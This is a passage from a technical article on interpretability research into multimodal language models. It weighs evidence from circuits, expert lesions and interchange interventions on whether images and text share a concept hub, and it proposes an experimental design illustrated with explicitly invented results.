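(a′ − a) · ∂LD/∂a

The derivative measures how much LD changes when the activation rises slightly. If a neuron's activation is 3 when the input has two bananas and 1 when it has three, and LD rises by 0.5 per unit of activation, replacing the 3 with the 1 should lower LD by about 1. The method needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives for all components together. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimates that it is about 30,000 times faster than patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

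The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in activation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) points out that the derivative can be close to zero for the original input even when a larger change would matter a lot, so it averages the derivative over several mixtures of the two inputs. Even so, attribution patching is better at suggesting which components matter than at proving it. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways the basic version can miss important components.

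Researchers then keep the components with the highest scores and check whether they are enough for the task. They give every other component its activation from the alternative input, and calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (LD<sub>circuit</sub> − LD<sub>none</sub>) / (LD<sub>full</sub> − LD<sub>none</sub>)

Here LD<sub>full</sub> is the intact model's score, and LD<sub>none</sub> is the score when researchers replace every component's activation. If the intact model scores 4, the fully altered model −4 and the circuit 2.6, the faithfulness is 6.6/8, or about 83%.

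### Picture and text versions of the same task

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, used this method to compare circuits for pictures and text in Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma 3, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model two versions of five tasks:

- counting objects of one kind in a picture or in a list of words
- solving a calculation such as "56 + 14", printed in an image or typed
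- naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, shown in a picture or described in words
- recalling a fact about a person or landmark from a photograph or a name
- judging whether a scene in an image or a caption is happy, sad or neutral

The fact task comes closest to testing concept binding, because the model has to recognise the same athlete from either a photograph or a name.

For each model, task and modality, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. The text circuits contained 1 to 20% of the model's components, and the picture circuits 3 to 20%. A component is an attention head or neuron at a particular position, so picture circuits tend to need more components because pictures have more tokens.

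The researchers then divided each circuit into the components at the positions of the picture or its text equivalent, at the question, and at the last position, where the model produces the answer. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, as Lin and colleagues did for lists of neurons, and adjusted it so that 0% is the overlap of random circuits and 100% is a perfect match. The adjusted overlap averaged 18%.

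Components in different circuits may still do the same job. To test this, the researchers replaced one part of the text circuit, such as the part at the question, with the corresponding part of the picture circuit, and vice versa. If the two parts do the same job, the new circuit should remain faithful.

| Part of the circuit | Average overlap | Effect of swapping the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Picture or equivalent text | Almost none | Faithfulness drops to the level of random components |
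| Question | 12% | Little effect |
| Answer | 38% | Little effect |

The models therefore seem to process pictures differently from their text equivalents, but to handle the question and answer similarly in both versions. The low overlap in components at the question is surprising because its wording is nearly the same in both.

The overlap figures probably understate how much the circuits share. If a text circuit has 100 components at the question positions and all of them are among the 400 in the picture circuit, the overlap is only 25%. The adjustment for random circuits does not correct for this difference in size. Some of the picture circuits were four or five times larger than the text circuits, although many of the extra components were probably at the image positions.

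### Would two text circuits match any better?

Low overlap between image and text circuits is weak evidence of separate components unless circuits for the same task in the same modality overlap much more. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured same-task overlap in three language models by repeatedly drawing new samples from the same set of text examples and searching for a circuit each time. The circuits overlapped by only 56% on average. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a more accurate scoring method makes circuits at least as stable, and often more stable, which suggests that part of the variation is noise in the estimates.

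Small changes to a text task can also change its circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared the circuits for 136 pairs of task variants, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. The two circuits in a pair typically overlapped by about 50%. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked for the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in seven neither did. In one Qwen model, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 93% on that task but only 27% on recalling the eighth item.

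These figures are much higher than 12%, but the comparison is not exact. Méloux's and Rai's teams counted connections between larger components, whereas Nikankin and colleagues counted single neurons and attention heads. Comparing two picture circuits from different samples, in the same way as the picture and text circuits were compared, would give a better baseline.

Circuits with different components can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five language models and extracted 75 circuits that copy a word from earlier in a text. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but each worked almost equally well on both kinds of word. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small models that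 did use different components for two tasks, and their tests detected the difference.

Swapping circuits between tasks is therefore more informative than measuring overlap alone. In another example, from GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for naming a thing's category and naming a capital's country shared 58% of their components. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 61% on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 20% on the category task. Two circuits for comparing numbers had a similar overlap of 64%, and each worked well on the other's task.

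### What do interchangeable parts mean for a hub?

Nikankin and colleagues interpret their results as a form of redundancy, in which different components perform the same function at the question and the answer. Network D from the earlier toy example, which has two copies of the same group of units, shows how this could happen. If one copy scores slightly higher for pictures and the other for words, a search that keeps only the best components may find two circuits that share no components, even though neither copy is specific to one modality.

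If the components are interchangeable, that is evidence against a strict hub, because information would not have to pass through one particular set of components. But the swap leaves in place the components that both circuits share. The shared 12% at the question could be essential, as the shared core was in Makou and colleagues' study. Removing only those components from both circuits would show whether the model needs them.

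The result fits better with a shared code. A swap works only if later layers can use the output of either set of components. The simplest explanation is that both sets add similar information to the residual stream along similar directions. The two modalities could then share a subspace even though different neurons write to it.

A single circuit found from a mix of image and text tasks could contain two separate mechanisms, so it would not prove that there is a hub even if it worked for both. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with a task about which object is in which box, they found a single circuit with a faithfulness of 92% on arithmetic and 70% on boxes. But the circuits found for each task separately failed on the other task, and the mixed circuit had mostly combined their components.

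### Can text-like image vectors improve answers?

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task, accuracy was higher with text than with pictures. Gemma 3, for example, got 76% right when given a text description of the row of coloured objects, but only 46% when given a picture. Nikankin and colleagues found that the image vectors become more similar to the vectors of the equivalent text in later layers. They suspected this happens too late, after the model has already added information from the picture to its representation of the question.

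They tested this with back-patching, which involved running the model once, recording the image vectors in later layers, and running it again with those vectors inserted in earlier layers. The model could then use image vectors that were more text-like from the start of processing the question. In Gemma 3, counting improved most when vectors from around layer 36 replaced those around layer 5.

Back-patching raised accuracy on pictures by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about a third of the gap with text. The largest gain was 17.8 points, for Pixtral's judgements of mood. Accuracy in recalling facts rose by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. On 3,000 general questions about photographs, the three models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points.

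To test whether the extra processing, rather than the similarity to text, could explain the improvement, the researchers also back-patched the text versions. Accuracy rose less than for the image versions in about 79% of the settings they compared, but several text scores were already above 97% and had little room to rise. The researchers also reported the best combination of layers for each model and task, which probably overstates the benefit. The results support the idea that later layers convert image vectors into a more useful form, but they don't show whether that form is useful because it resembles text.

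### Experts that process mostly images

Some models contain larger units that researchers can switch off. In a mixture-of-experts model, many small networks called experts replace the feed-forward layer. For each token, a router scores the experts and activates the few with the highest scores. If E<sub>i</sub>(x) is the output of expert i for the vector x, the layer adds

Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> E<sub>i</sub>(x)

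to the residual stream, where the sum runs over the active experts and the weights w<sub>i</sub> come from the router. The version of Qwen3-VL with 30 billion parameters has 48 such layers with 128 experts each, and activates eight per layer for each token. All tokens have access to the same experts, so the router's choices show which experts process images and which process text.

Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, found two distinct groups of experts in this model. One group of 462 experts received at most 5% of their tokens from text, while another group of 433 received 60 to 65%. *MoEMB* (2026) describes a different model in which most active experts in the early layers process mainly images or mainly text, while deeper layers increasingly use a small set of experts for all modalities.

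That pattern resembles spokes leading to a hub, but it shows only where the router sends tokens. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, tested which experts the models depend on. They called an expert vision-exclusive if it received an above-average share of image tokens and that share was over ten times its share of text tokens. In Qwen3-VL, 727 experts (12%) met this definition, and they received about a quarter of all image-token routing.

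Routing seems to depend more on what the input looks like than on what it means. Pictures drawn with typed characters reached the vision-exclusive experts more often than written descriptions of the same things. Shuffling the characters made the pictures unrecognisable but did not change the routing.

### Scoped lesions

Ge and colleagues removed experts either by blocking the router from choosing them, so that each token went to its next-best experts, or by letting the router choose them but setting their output to zero. They then tested the models on eight sets of questions about pictures, including whether an object was present, where small details were and what words were printed.

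Blocking all 727 vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL lowered accuracy by less than one point on average. On the five main tests, blocking the same number of random experts lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Blocking the 462 experts that Marsili and colleagues identified changed no score by more than two points.

The researchers also examined the 16 experts in each layer that received the most image tokens. Of these 768 experts, 344 were vision-exclusive. The other 424, called dual-use experts, also processed a substantial amount of text. The two groups received similar shares of the image tokens, but blocking the vision-exclusive experts lowered performance by an average of 0.7 points, compared with 31.5 points for the dual-use experts.

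As in Lin and colleagues' experiment with sound, removing these experts at every position cannot show whether the model needs them to process the input or to answer the question. Ge and colleagues therefore used scoped lesions, which remove experts only at image positions or only at text positions (the question and answer). Removing the 424 dual-use experts lowered the score by 1.0 point at image positions and by 30.0 points at text positions.

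The experiments were repeated on Kimi-VL and the 26-billion-parameter Gemma-4. The table gives the average change in accuracy on the five main tests, in percentage points. The last row is for ARC-Easy, a test of text-only science questions.

| Lesion | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-exclusive experts, all positions | −0.8 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Dual-use experts, all positions | −37.5 | −2.8 | −13.5 |
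| Dual-use experts, image positions | −1.7 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| Dual-use experts, text positions | −34.8 | −1.3 | −10.2 |
| All routed experts, image positions | −3.0 | −2.0 | −25.5 |
| All routed experts, text positions | −45.0 | −37.2 | −37.0 |
| Dual-use experts, all positions: ARC-Easy | −22.0 | −3.0 | −5.5 |

In every model, removing the vision-exclusive experts did no more harm than removing random ones. Each test had only about 120 questions, so small changes in individual scores mean little. The clearest loss was in Gemma-4, which scored 5.8 points lower on pairs of pictures that CLIP tends to confuse.

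Qwen3-VL evidently needs almost no feed-forward processing at image positions. Similarly, Fan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 did almost as well on general questions after being retrained without such processing. The main exception is reading printed text. With all experts silenced at image positions, accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell by about 12 points in Qwen3-VL, 17 in Kimi-VL and 55 in Gemma-4.

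Gemma-4 also needs its experts at image positions for other tasks. It loses 25.5 points even though each layer also has an ordinary feed-forward network that the lesion leaves intact. The lesion also spares two always-active experts in each layer of Kimi-VL, so that model's small loss does not show that it can do without feed-forward processing of images.

Silencing all experts at text positions is too drastic to reveal much about how a model joins modalities. It reduced Qwen3-VL's score on ARC-Easy from 98.5% to 26%, about the level of guessing. A model that can no longer understand or answer questions will fail image tasks even if it still recognises what is in the picture.

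### Are the dual-use experts a hub?

Qwen3-VL's 424 dual-use experts look like a possible hub. Both modalities use them, and removing them hurts performance on every test with pictures. They also matter mainly at text positions, where information from the picture and the question comes together.

However, without these experts, the model also scored 22 points lower on ARC-Easy, which has no pictures. The experts may therefore handle general language processing that the model needs to understand questions and produce answers. This would explain the lower scores on the picture tests even if the experts play no role in joining modalities.

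The loss on ARC-Easy does not rule out a hub, because damage to a hub should also impair concepts accessed through words. If the damaged components are a hub, abilities that do not depend on concepts should survive, as in semantic dementia, but Ge and colleagues did not test this.

The damage was also greater on the image task. Accuracy at judging whether an object was in a picture fell from 92.5% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the science questions in ARC-Easy fell only to 76.5%. The dual-use experts may matter more for using information from pictures than for language in general, or the science questions may be easy enough for a damaged model to answer.

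Other results are evidence against treating shared experts as a hub. Ge and colleagues also blocked 737 experts in Qwen3-VL that both modalities clearly use, since each received an above-average share of both image and text tokens. Blocking them at text positions lowered performance on the five main tests by 12.8 points, compared with 34.8 for the 424 dual-use experts. In Kimi-VL, removing the dual-use experts had little effect.

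Kim (2026), in *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured how much a layer's output changed when one expert was missing, separately for image and text tokens. In some layers, the ranking of experts by their effect on image tokens was almost unrelated to the ranking for text tokens, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.05. If a few experts served as a hub, those that mattered most for images should often have mattered most for text as well. These correlations are weaker evidence than a lesion, because a large change in a layer's output at image positions may have little effect on the answer.

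Kim then used the rankings to choose which experts to remove permanently. The method kept experts that mattered for text and removed those that mattered for image tokens that received little attention from text tokens. On most multimodal tests, it worked better than methods that did not distinguish image from text tokens. This fits with Ge and colleagues' finding that models depend on their experts mainly at text positions.

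Multimodal models also appear to reuse parts of their language models to reason about pictures. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) compared a text-only mathematics model with a vision-language model from the same Qwen family. Of the 6,312 neurons the study linked to reasoning in at least one model, 4,703 were linked to it in both. Such reuse could make general language machinery look like a hub. However, the study compared two models rather than picture and text tasks within one model.

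An expert is also much larger than a neuron, so a picture task and a text task could need the same expert but use different neurons within it. Ge and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the low overlap that Nikankin and colleagues found at the question. Removing experts also leaves the attention heads in place, so it cannot reveal a hub made of them.

### Why does activity not prove need?

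Ge and colleagues found that the vision-exclusive experts process detailed and relevant parts of pictures, and that their outputs are about as large as those of other experts. Yet the models do almost as well without the vision-exclusive experts.

One possible reason is degeneracy, which means that different components can do the same job. Neuroscientists face this problem too, because a brain scan can show that an area is active during a task, yet a patient without that area may still do the task using other areas. A harmless lesion also doesn't prove that a component does nothing in the intact system, as network D illustrates.

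Ge and colleagues attribute their results to degeneracy, and Gemma-4 provides the best evidence for it. Removing its vision-exclusive experts lowered its score by only one point, because the router could send image tokens to other experts. Silencing all the routed experts at image positions lowered the score by 25.5 points, so the model needed some routed experts there, though not the vision-exclusive ones in particular.

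Degeneracy is a less convincing explanation for most tasks in Qwen3-VL. Silencing all of its experts at image positions lowered scores by only three points on average, even though no other feed-forward components remained there to take over. Most feed-forward processing at image positions therefore seems unnecessary for these tests. Reading printed text is an exception, because performance held up when only the vision-exclusive experts were silenced but fell when all experts were.

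Training may create experts that the model does not need. Mixture-of-experts models usually have a load-balancing mechanism that pushes the router to use all experts instead of only a few. A picture typically produces many more tokens than a question, so the router can easily balance the load by spreading image tokens over experts that text rarely uses.

Kimi-VL balances its experts by adding a learned number to each expert's routing score. When Ge and colleagues removed these numbers, the count of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53, but no test score changed by more than five points. They also trained Qwen3-VL further on text alone. The model used its vision-exclusive experts much more for text only under a strong form of load balancing, and this increased use neither improved its text predictions nor clearly harmed its performance on images.

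Load balancing does not explain why Gemma-4 depends on its experts at image positions. Without the added numbers, Kimi-VL concentrated its image tokens on a few experts about as much as Gemma-4 did, yet silencing all of Kimi-VL's experts at those positions lowered its score by only 3.8 points. Gemma-4 represents a picture with at most 280 tokens, compared with 1,024 in Kimi-VL and 1,280 in Qwen3-VL, so each of its image tokens may need more processing. Ge and colleagues did not test this.

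## Which experiments could tell a hub from a distributed code?

Every method, including lesioning, has typical errors and can give ambiguous results. Most address only one or two of the three questions: whether the modalities share a code, whether the code is confined to one part of the model, and whether it is sparse. In the table, a false positive is a result that indicates a shared, confined or sparse code when the model has none, and a false negative is a result that misses one the model has. Probes are simple classifiers trained to recognise a concept from a model's activations.

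| Method | What it can test | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity measures | Shared | Models with no common parts agree on broad categories, as Koepke and colleagues found | Most of each vector has nothing to do with the concept, or captions are poor, as Herbst and colleagues found |
| Probes | Shared, if trained on one modality and tested on another | The probe detects information that the model does not use | A simple classifier misses a complex code |
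| Logit lens | Shared, layer by layer | The vector reflects the next word instead of the input | The vector represents the concept but resembles no output word, as in Krojer and colleagues' comparison |
| SAEs | Shared; sparse in directions, not neurons | A small SAE merges two similar directions, as Lee and colleagues proved | One direction looks like two because few units can be active, as in the split that Papadimitriou and colleagues found |
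| Patching | Confined; also shared, if the swap crosses modalities | The swap puts the model into a state that no real input produces | The chosen site holds only part of the information |
| Direction removal | Shared; confined to certain layers | An averaged direction disrupts two separate codes, as in network C | The concept also lies along other directions |
| Circuits | Confined and sparse; shared, if researchers compare modalities | One circuit combines two mechanisms, as in Rai and colleagues' mixed tasks | Interchangeable components look like separate mechanisms, as Nikankin and colleagues' swaps suggest |
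| Lesions | All three, with the right controls | The lesion damages language or the ability to answer | Other components compensate, as in Gong and colleagues' name task |

### Interchange interventions

Patching is also known as interchange intervention, the term *pyvene* (2024) uses in describing a software library for such experiments. Researchers run the model on one input, the base, and replace some of its activations with those from another input, the source.

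A test for a shared code could use a photograph of a dog with the question "What animal is this?" as the base, and a written description of a cat with the same question as the source. If swapping an activation from the source into the base changes the answer to "cat", the later layers can use an activation from a text run in place of one from an image run. The photograph may occupy 576 positions and the word "cat" only one, so the swap is easiest at the positions of the question, which both runs share.

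In a late layer, the swap might transfer the finished answer instead of the concept. Shuffling the answer letters, as *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* does, could distinguish the two. Suppose "cat" is option B in the source and option D in the base. An answer of D after the swap means that the concept transferred, and B means that only the letter did.

Researchers also need to know how much replacing activations disturbs the model, whatever the replacement contains. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* describes swapping in activations from the same image, and from a version in which an irrelevant object has a different colour. Neither swap should change the answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check, using an unrelated image that matched the original in prompt, topic and object counts.

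A failed swap can mean that researchers chose too small a site. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers tried to make a model mistake which of two coloured squares was on the left. Swapping only the image tokens that showed the squares did not reliably change the answer, but also swapping the strips of background around them did. The background tokens evidently carried information about the squares' order.

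Swaps can also suggest a localised site. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports swaps between photographs and their mirror images. Swapping only the tokens for the objects' names changed the model's judgement of left and right in a narrow band of intermediate layers. However, both runs contained pictures, and the experiment tested the objects' positions rather than their identities. A swap between an image run and a text run would test for a shared concept more directly.

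### Distributed alignment search

Replacing a whole vector does not show which part of it carries the concept. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and his colleagues introduced, learns which directions to swap. If h<sub>b</sub> is the base vector, h<sub>s</sub> is the source vector, and the columns of P are k directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, the swap is

h<sub>b</sub> ← h<sub>b</sub> + PP<sup>T</sup>(h<sub>s</sub> − h<sub>b</sub>)

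This replaces the part of h<sub>b</sub> that lies along the chosen directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The search starts with random directions, runs the model with the swap, and adjusts P to make the source's answer more likely, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

To test for a shared code with DAS, researchers could learn P from pairs of text prompts and then use it, without further training, to swap between photographs. If the swap worked as well for photographs as for text, the model would probably be using the same subspace for both. But, like direction removal, this test would not show whether the code is sparse.

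### When a learned subspace misleads

A successful swap does not prove that the model normally uses the subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that DAS can combine a direction that differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output with an unrelated "dormant" direction, which could affect the output but is normally the same for both inputs.

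Suppose an activation has two numbers. Changing the input from a dog to a cat raises the first number by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, but later layers use only the second. Swapping the whole activation therefore has no effect on the output. Now suppose DAS returns the direction halfway between the two, d = (1, 1)/√2. The dog and cat activations differ by (1, 0), and the part of that difference along d is (0.5, 0.5). Swapping only that part raises the second number by 0.5 and changes the output, although changing the input from a dog to a cat does neither.

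Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a feed-forward layer during the sentence task with Mary and John. Swapping along it lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 47%, but swapping the layer's whole activation did not lower it at all. Zhengxuan Wu and other researchers who work on DAS replied that such effects can still be meaningful, for example if the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect to find similar directions in many feed-forward layers, including ones that play almost no part in the task.

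The newest work on this problem is by Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They use the effect of swapping the whole vector as a reference, since that swap involves no learning. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base vectors, and let w be the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each direction. For small changes, swapping along d has the effect

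e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

If researchers split the space into directions at right angles, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of the whole swap. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. The largest effect any single direction can have is

½ (w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

In the example above, w is (0, 1), so the whole swap has an effect of 0 and the best direction an effect of 0.5. If w were (1, 1), the whole swap would have an effect of 1 and the best direction about 1.21. DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps falling as the effect grows, so it tends to find directions with a larger effect than the whole swap.

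Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in six small language models. In one film review, swapping the whole vector at the word "cherished" in layer 10 moved the model's verdict 9% as far as replacing the entire review did, while swapping along the direction that DAS learned moved it 86% as far. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole swap instead of maximising its own, most of the excess disappeared.

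DAS can mislead the search for a hub by making a confined concept look widespread. At 4,300 sites, the learned direction had an effect but the whole swap had no significant positive effect, even when the researchers combined it with a swap at a second site. Most of these effects were small, but a map that counted every significant one would include many sites the model may not use.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of swapping the whole vector next to every learned effect, and not treating any excess over it as stronger evidence. They also recommend repeating the swap with later attention patterns held fixed, because changes in attention accounted for over half of the total excess inside the models. An excess does not prove that the direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that also had a larger effect than the whole vector, and further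 tests supported the view that the model uses it.

These studies used only text. Swapping between images and text would add another risk because of the modality gap. If every base were a photograph of a dog and every source a text about a cat, Δ would include the constant difference between images and text, and DAS could use that difference to produce the answer "cat". Swapping in both directions, with every concept appearing equally often in each modality, would prevent this.

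### Self-repair

Lesions avoid the problem of learned directions, but other components may compensate for the damage, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that switching off one attention layer caused another to contribute more to the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found a similar effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text, although the repair was incomplete and varied from head to head.

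Gong and colleagues tested whether their measure of growing importance identifies backups for a particular circuit or only components that respond to damage in general. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads in GPT-2 small for 16 sets whose removal did about as much damage as removing the three main heads. When they removed the main heads, their method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time. When they removed the matched sets instead, this fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. Control sets matched on damage are therefore a more demanding test than sets matched on size alone.

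The strength of a lesion also depends on the value that replaces the activation. Ahmad and colleagues measure this strength as a dose. If a neuron's activation is a<sub>dog</sub> for a dog and a<sub>cat</sub> for a cat, m is the midpoint between them, and v is the replacement, the dose is

λ = 2(v − m) / (a<sub>dog</sub> − a<sub>cat</sub>)

For a dog, a dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between dog and cat, and −1 gives it the value for a cat. If the neuron's activation is 3 for dog and 1 for cat in photographs, but 8 and 6 in words, setting it to zero is a dose of −2 for photographs and −7 for words. This would disturb words far more, even though dog and cat differ by 2 in both modalities. Setting the neuron to the midpoint between dog and cat in each modality would make the lesions comparable.

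A multimodal model can also stop mentioning a concept while still representing it internally. Deng and colleagues subtracted a concept's vector while models processed pictures that showed the concept. The models mentioned the concept less, but their internal activity for it rose, which the researchers interpret as compensation for the mismatch with the picture. A lesion study therefore needs tests that don't depend on the model naming the concept.

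### A design that could separate the accounts

The following design is a proposal, not a published protocol. It combines controls that researchers have mostly used in separate studies.

The model would be tested on the same concepts as photographs, recordings and words, with only one modality in each test. For example, it would see a photograph of a puppy and choose which of four other photographs shows the same kind of animal, or read a description and choose the matching one from four others. It would answer with a letter, so it would not need to name the animal. The matching photographs should look quite different from each other, so that the model cannot succeed by comparing colours or shapes.

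1. Rank neurons and attention heads by their effect on the photograph test, without using any words or recordings. Replace the activations of the highest-ranked units with their average for each modality, then test the model on new photographs, words and recordings. Repeat the experiment with units chosen from words, and again with units chosen from recordings.
2. Remove sets of increasing size, from a tiny share of the model's units to a fifth or more.
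3. Compare each set with random sets of the same size from the same layers, from other layers, and with sets that do the same overall damage.
4. Test abilities that do not depend on concepts, such as copying a word, correcting grammar, choosing the brightest of four pictures or choosing the highest of four tones. The last two use the same answer letters, so they also show whether the model can still give an answer.
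5. Remove pairs of sites, to find copies that can replace each other.
6. Include both fine distinctions, such as dog and wolf, and broad ones, such as dog and lorry.

Researchers would run the experiment on the whole backbone and also on one band of layers at a time, because a model with a hub also has parts that process only images. A ranking based on photographs might select those parts instead of the hub.

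Pairs of sites need a comparison with the sum of their separate effects. If L is the loss of accuracy, the extra damage from removing A and B together is

L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B)

If removing either site alone lowers performance by 5% and removing both lowers it by 60%, the joint loss is 50 percentage points larger than the sum of the separate losses. The two sites may be copies of the same hub, or one may compensate when the other is removed. Measuring the effect at several degrees of removal would help to separate these explanations.

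### Two measures and some invented results

Two numbers could summarise the results. Cross-modal transfer is the loss in a modality that researchers did not use to choose the units, divided by the loss in the one they did use:

transfer = L<sub>untouched</sub> / L<sub>selected</sub>

Because the tests differ in difficulty, each loss L should be the share of accuracy above guessing that the lesion removes:

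L = (intact accuracy − accuracy after the lesion) / (intact accuracy − guessing)

Concentration is the smallest share of the model's units whose removal halves its accuracy above guessing. A lower share means the model depends on fewer units.

The following table uses invented numbers. They assume that guessing scores 25% and that the intact model scores 85% on photographs, 95% on words and 75% on recordings. In every row, researchers used photographs to choose which units to lesion, and the lesion lowered the photograph score to 55%, halfway between the intact score and guessing.

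| Invented model | Concentration | Location of the units | Words after lesion | Recordings after lesion | Transfer to words | Transfer to recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.3% | Layers 12–15 | 62% | 52% | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Separate codes | 0.4% | 20 layers | 92% | 72% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Shared code without a hub | 20% | All layers | 63% | 53% | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Link between photographs and words | 1% | Layers 12–15 | 66% | 72% | 0.83 | 0.12 |

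In the first row, the loss for words is (95 − 62)/(95 − 25), or 0.47. The loss for photographs is 0.5, so the transfer is 0.94. This result would favour a hub, provided that units chosen using words or recordings gave similar figures and that the model could still copy words and compare tones. With a hub, the model should also lose fine distinctions before broad ones, at about the same lesion size in every modality.

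In the second result, each modality has its own sparse code. This would favour the distributed-only account if no band of layers showed high transfer. In the third model, all modalities depend on the same units, but those units make up a fifth of the model and lie in every layer, so the model has a shared code without a hub. The fourth result would suggest that one area joins photographs and words, and that recordings take another route.

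But a hub does not have to be sparse. If it used most of the units in layers 12 to 15, concentration might be 8% instead of 0.3%. Ablating random sets of units from those layers would then do nearly as much damage as ablating the chosen units, while ablating random sets from other layers would do much less. Only this comparison between layers shows whether the code is confined, because concentration measures how few units the model needs, wherever they are.

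The size of the lesion also affects transfer. A lesion that destroys half of the backbone would probably reduce every test score to chance, so both losses and transfer would be 1 whether the model used a hub or a distributed code. Comparing models at the lesion size that lowers the photograph score halfway to chance avoids this problem.

### Which parts have researchers tried?

No study of a multimodal model appears to have combined all of these steps, but several have used some of them. Zhao and colleagues tested transfer between voices and faces, Lin and colleagues varied the size of their lesions, and Ge and colleagues used random controls and a text-only test.

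Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, chose neurons using one task and tested them on others. The four tasks were answering questions about pictures, reading text in them, writing captions and matching pictures with captions. Switching off the top 1% of neurons for a task lowered performance on that task by an average of 18% in LLaVA-1.5 and 22% in Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 1 to 2% for random sets of the same size. Switching off neurons that mattered for several tasks generally lowered performance more than switching off those that mattered for only one, especially when question answering was one of those tasks.

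Wang and colleagues describe this as a hub effect, but every task used pictures, so the hub would join tasks rather than modalities. They also ranked neurons by their direct contribution to the answer, which favours neurons that produce words. Testing the same neurons on written descriptions without pictures would be useful.

Studies of text-only models have used more realistic ranges of damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights in one component of one layer. They tested five models with about 1 billion parameters and scored the answers for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Damage to feed-forward layers more often led to vague or off-topic answers, while damage to attention affected fluency and word forms more.

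In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. When Roll and colleagues damaged several layers together, removing 25% of the weights in one feed-forward component made 41% of the answers repeat in loops. Similar damage to one attention component had almost no effect. An experiment that removes only one layer at a time could therefore miss a hub, especially in a large model.

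Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, asked a similar question about languages instead of modalities. In six models, they identified weights important for English, Chinese and French, and others important mainly for one language. They set the top 1% of each group to zero and measured how well the damaged models could predict brain activity in 112 people listening to a story. Zeroing the shared weights reduced prediction accuracy by 60%. Zeroing the weights for one language mainly affected predictions for native speakers of that language.

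This looks like a shared core with specialised parts around it, but the shared lesion may have been too severe to tell. In one model, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, which means the model lost far more than concepts. Cui and colleagues recommend varying the size of the lesion and comparing it with other lesions that harm language equally, and the proposed design includes both.

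Experiments on unlearning, which train a model to forget chosen facts, come closest to measuring transfer between pictures and text. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose 250 people, places and other things that models could recognise from both names and pictures. They trained Qwen3-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision to forget facts about them, using either text alone or text with a picture in place of the name. They then tested the models on the same facts in both forms, with new pictures.

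Training a model to forget with pictures carried over well to text questions, but training it to forget with text alone carried over poorly to questions with pictures. An earlier study, *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025), also found uneven transfer when a model learned a fact in one modality and researchers made it forget the fact in another.

If both routes depended on one store and unlearning erased the fact from it, forgetting should carry over in both directions. The results therefore count against the simplest kind of hub for facts. But unlearning may only block the route from a name to a fact and leave the fact intact, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of earlier methods. A hub could still supply the fact when the model receives a picture. Unlearning also changes weights in many layers or throughout the model, so it cannot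 show where the fact was stored.
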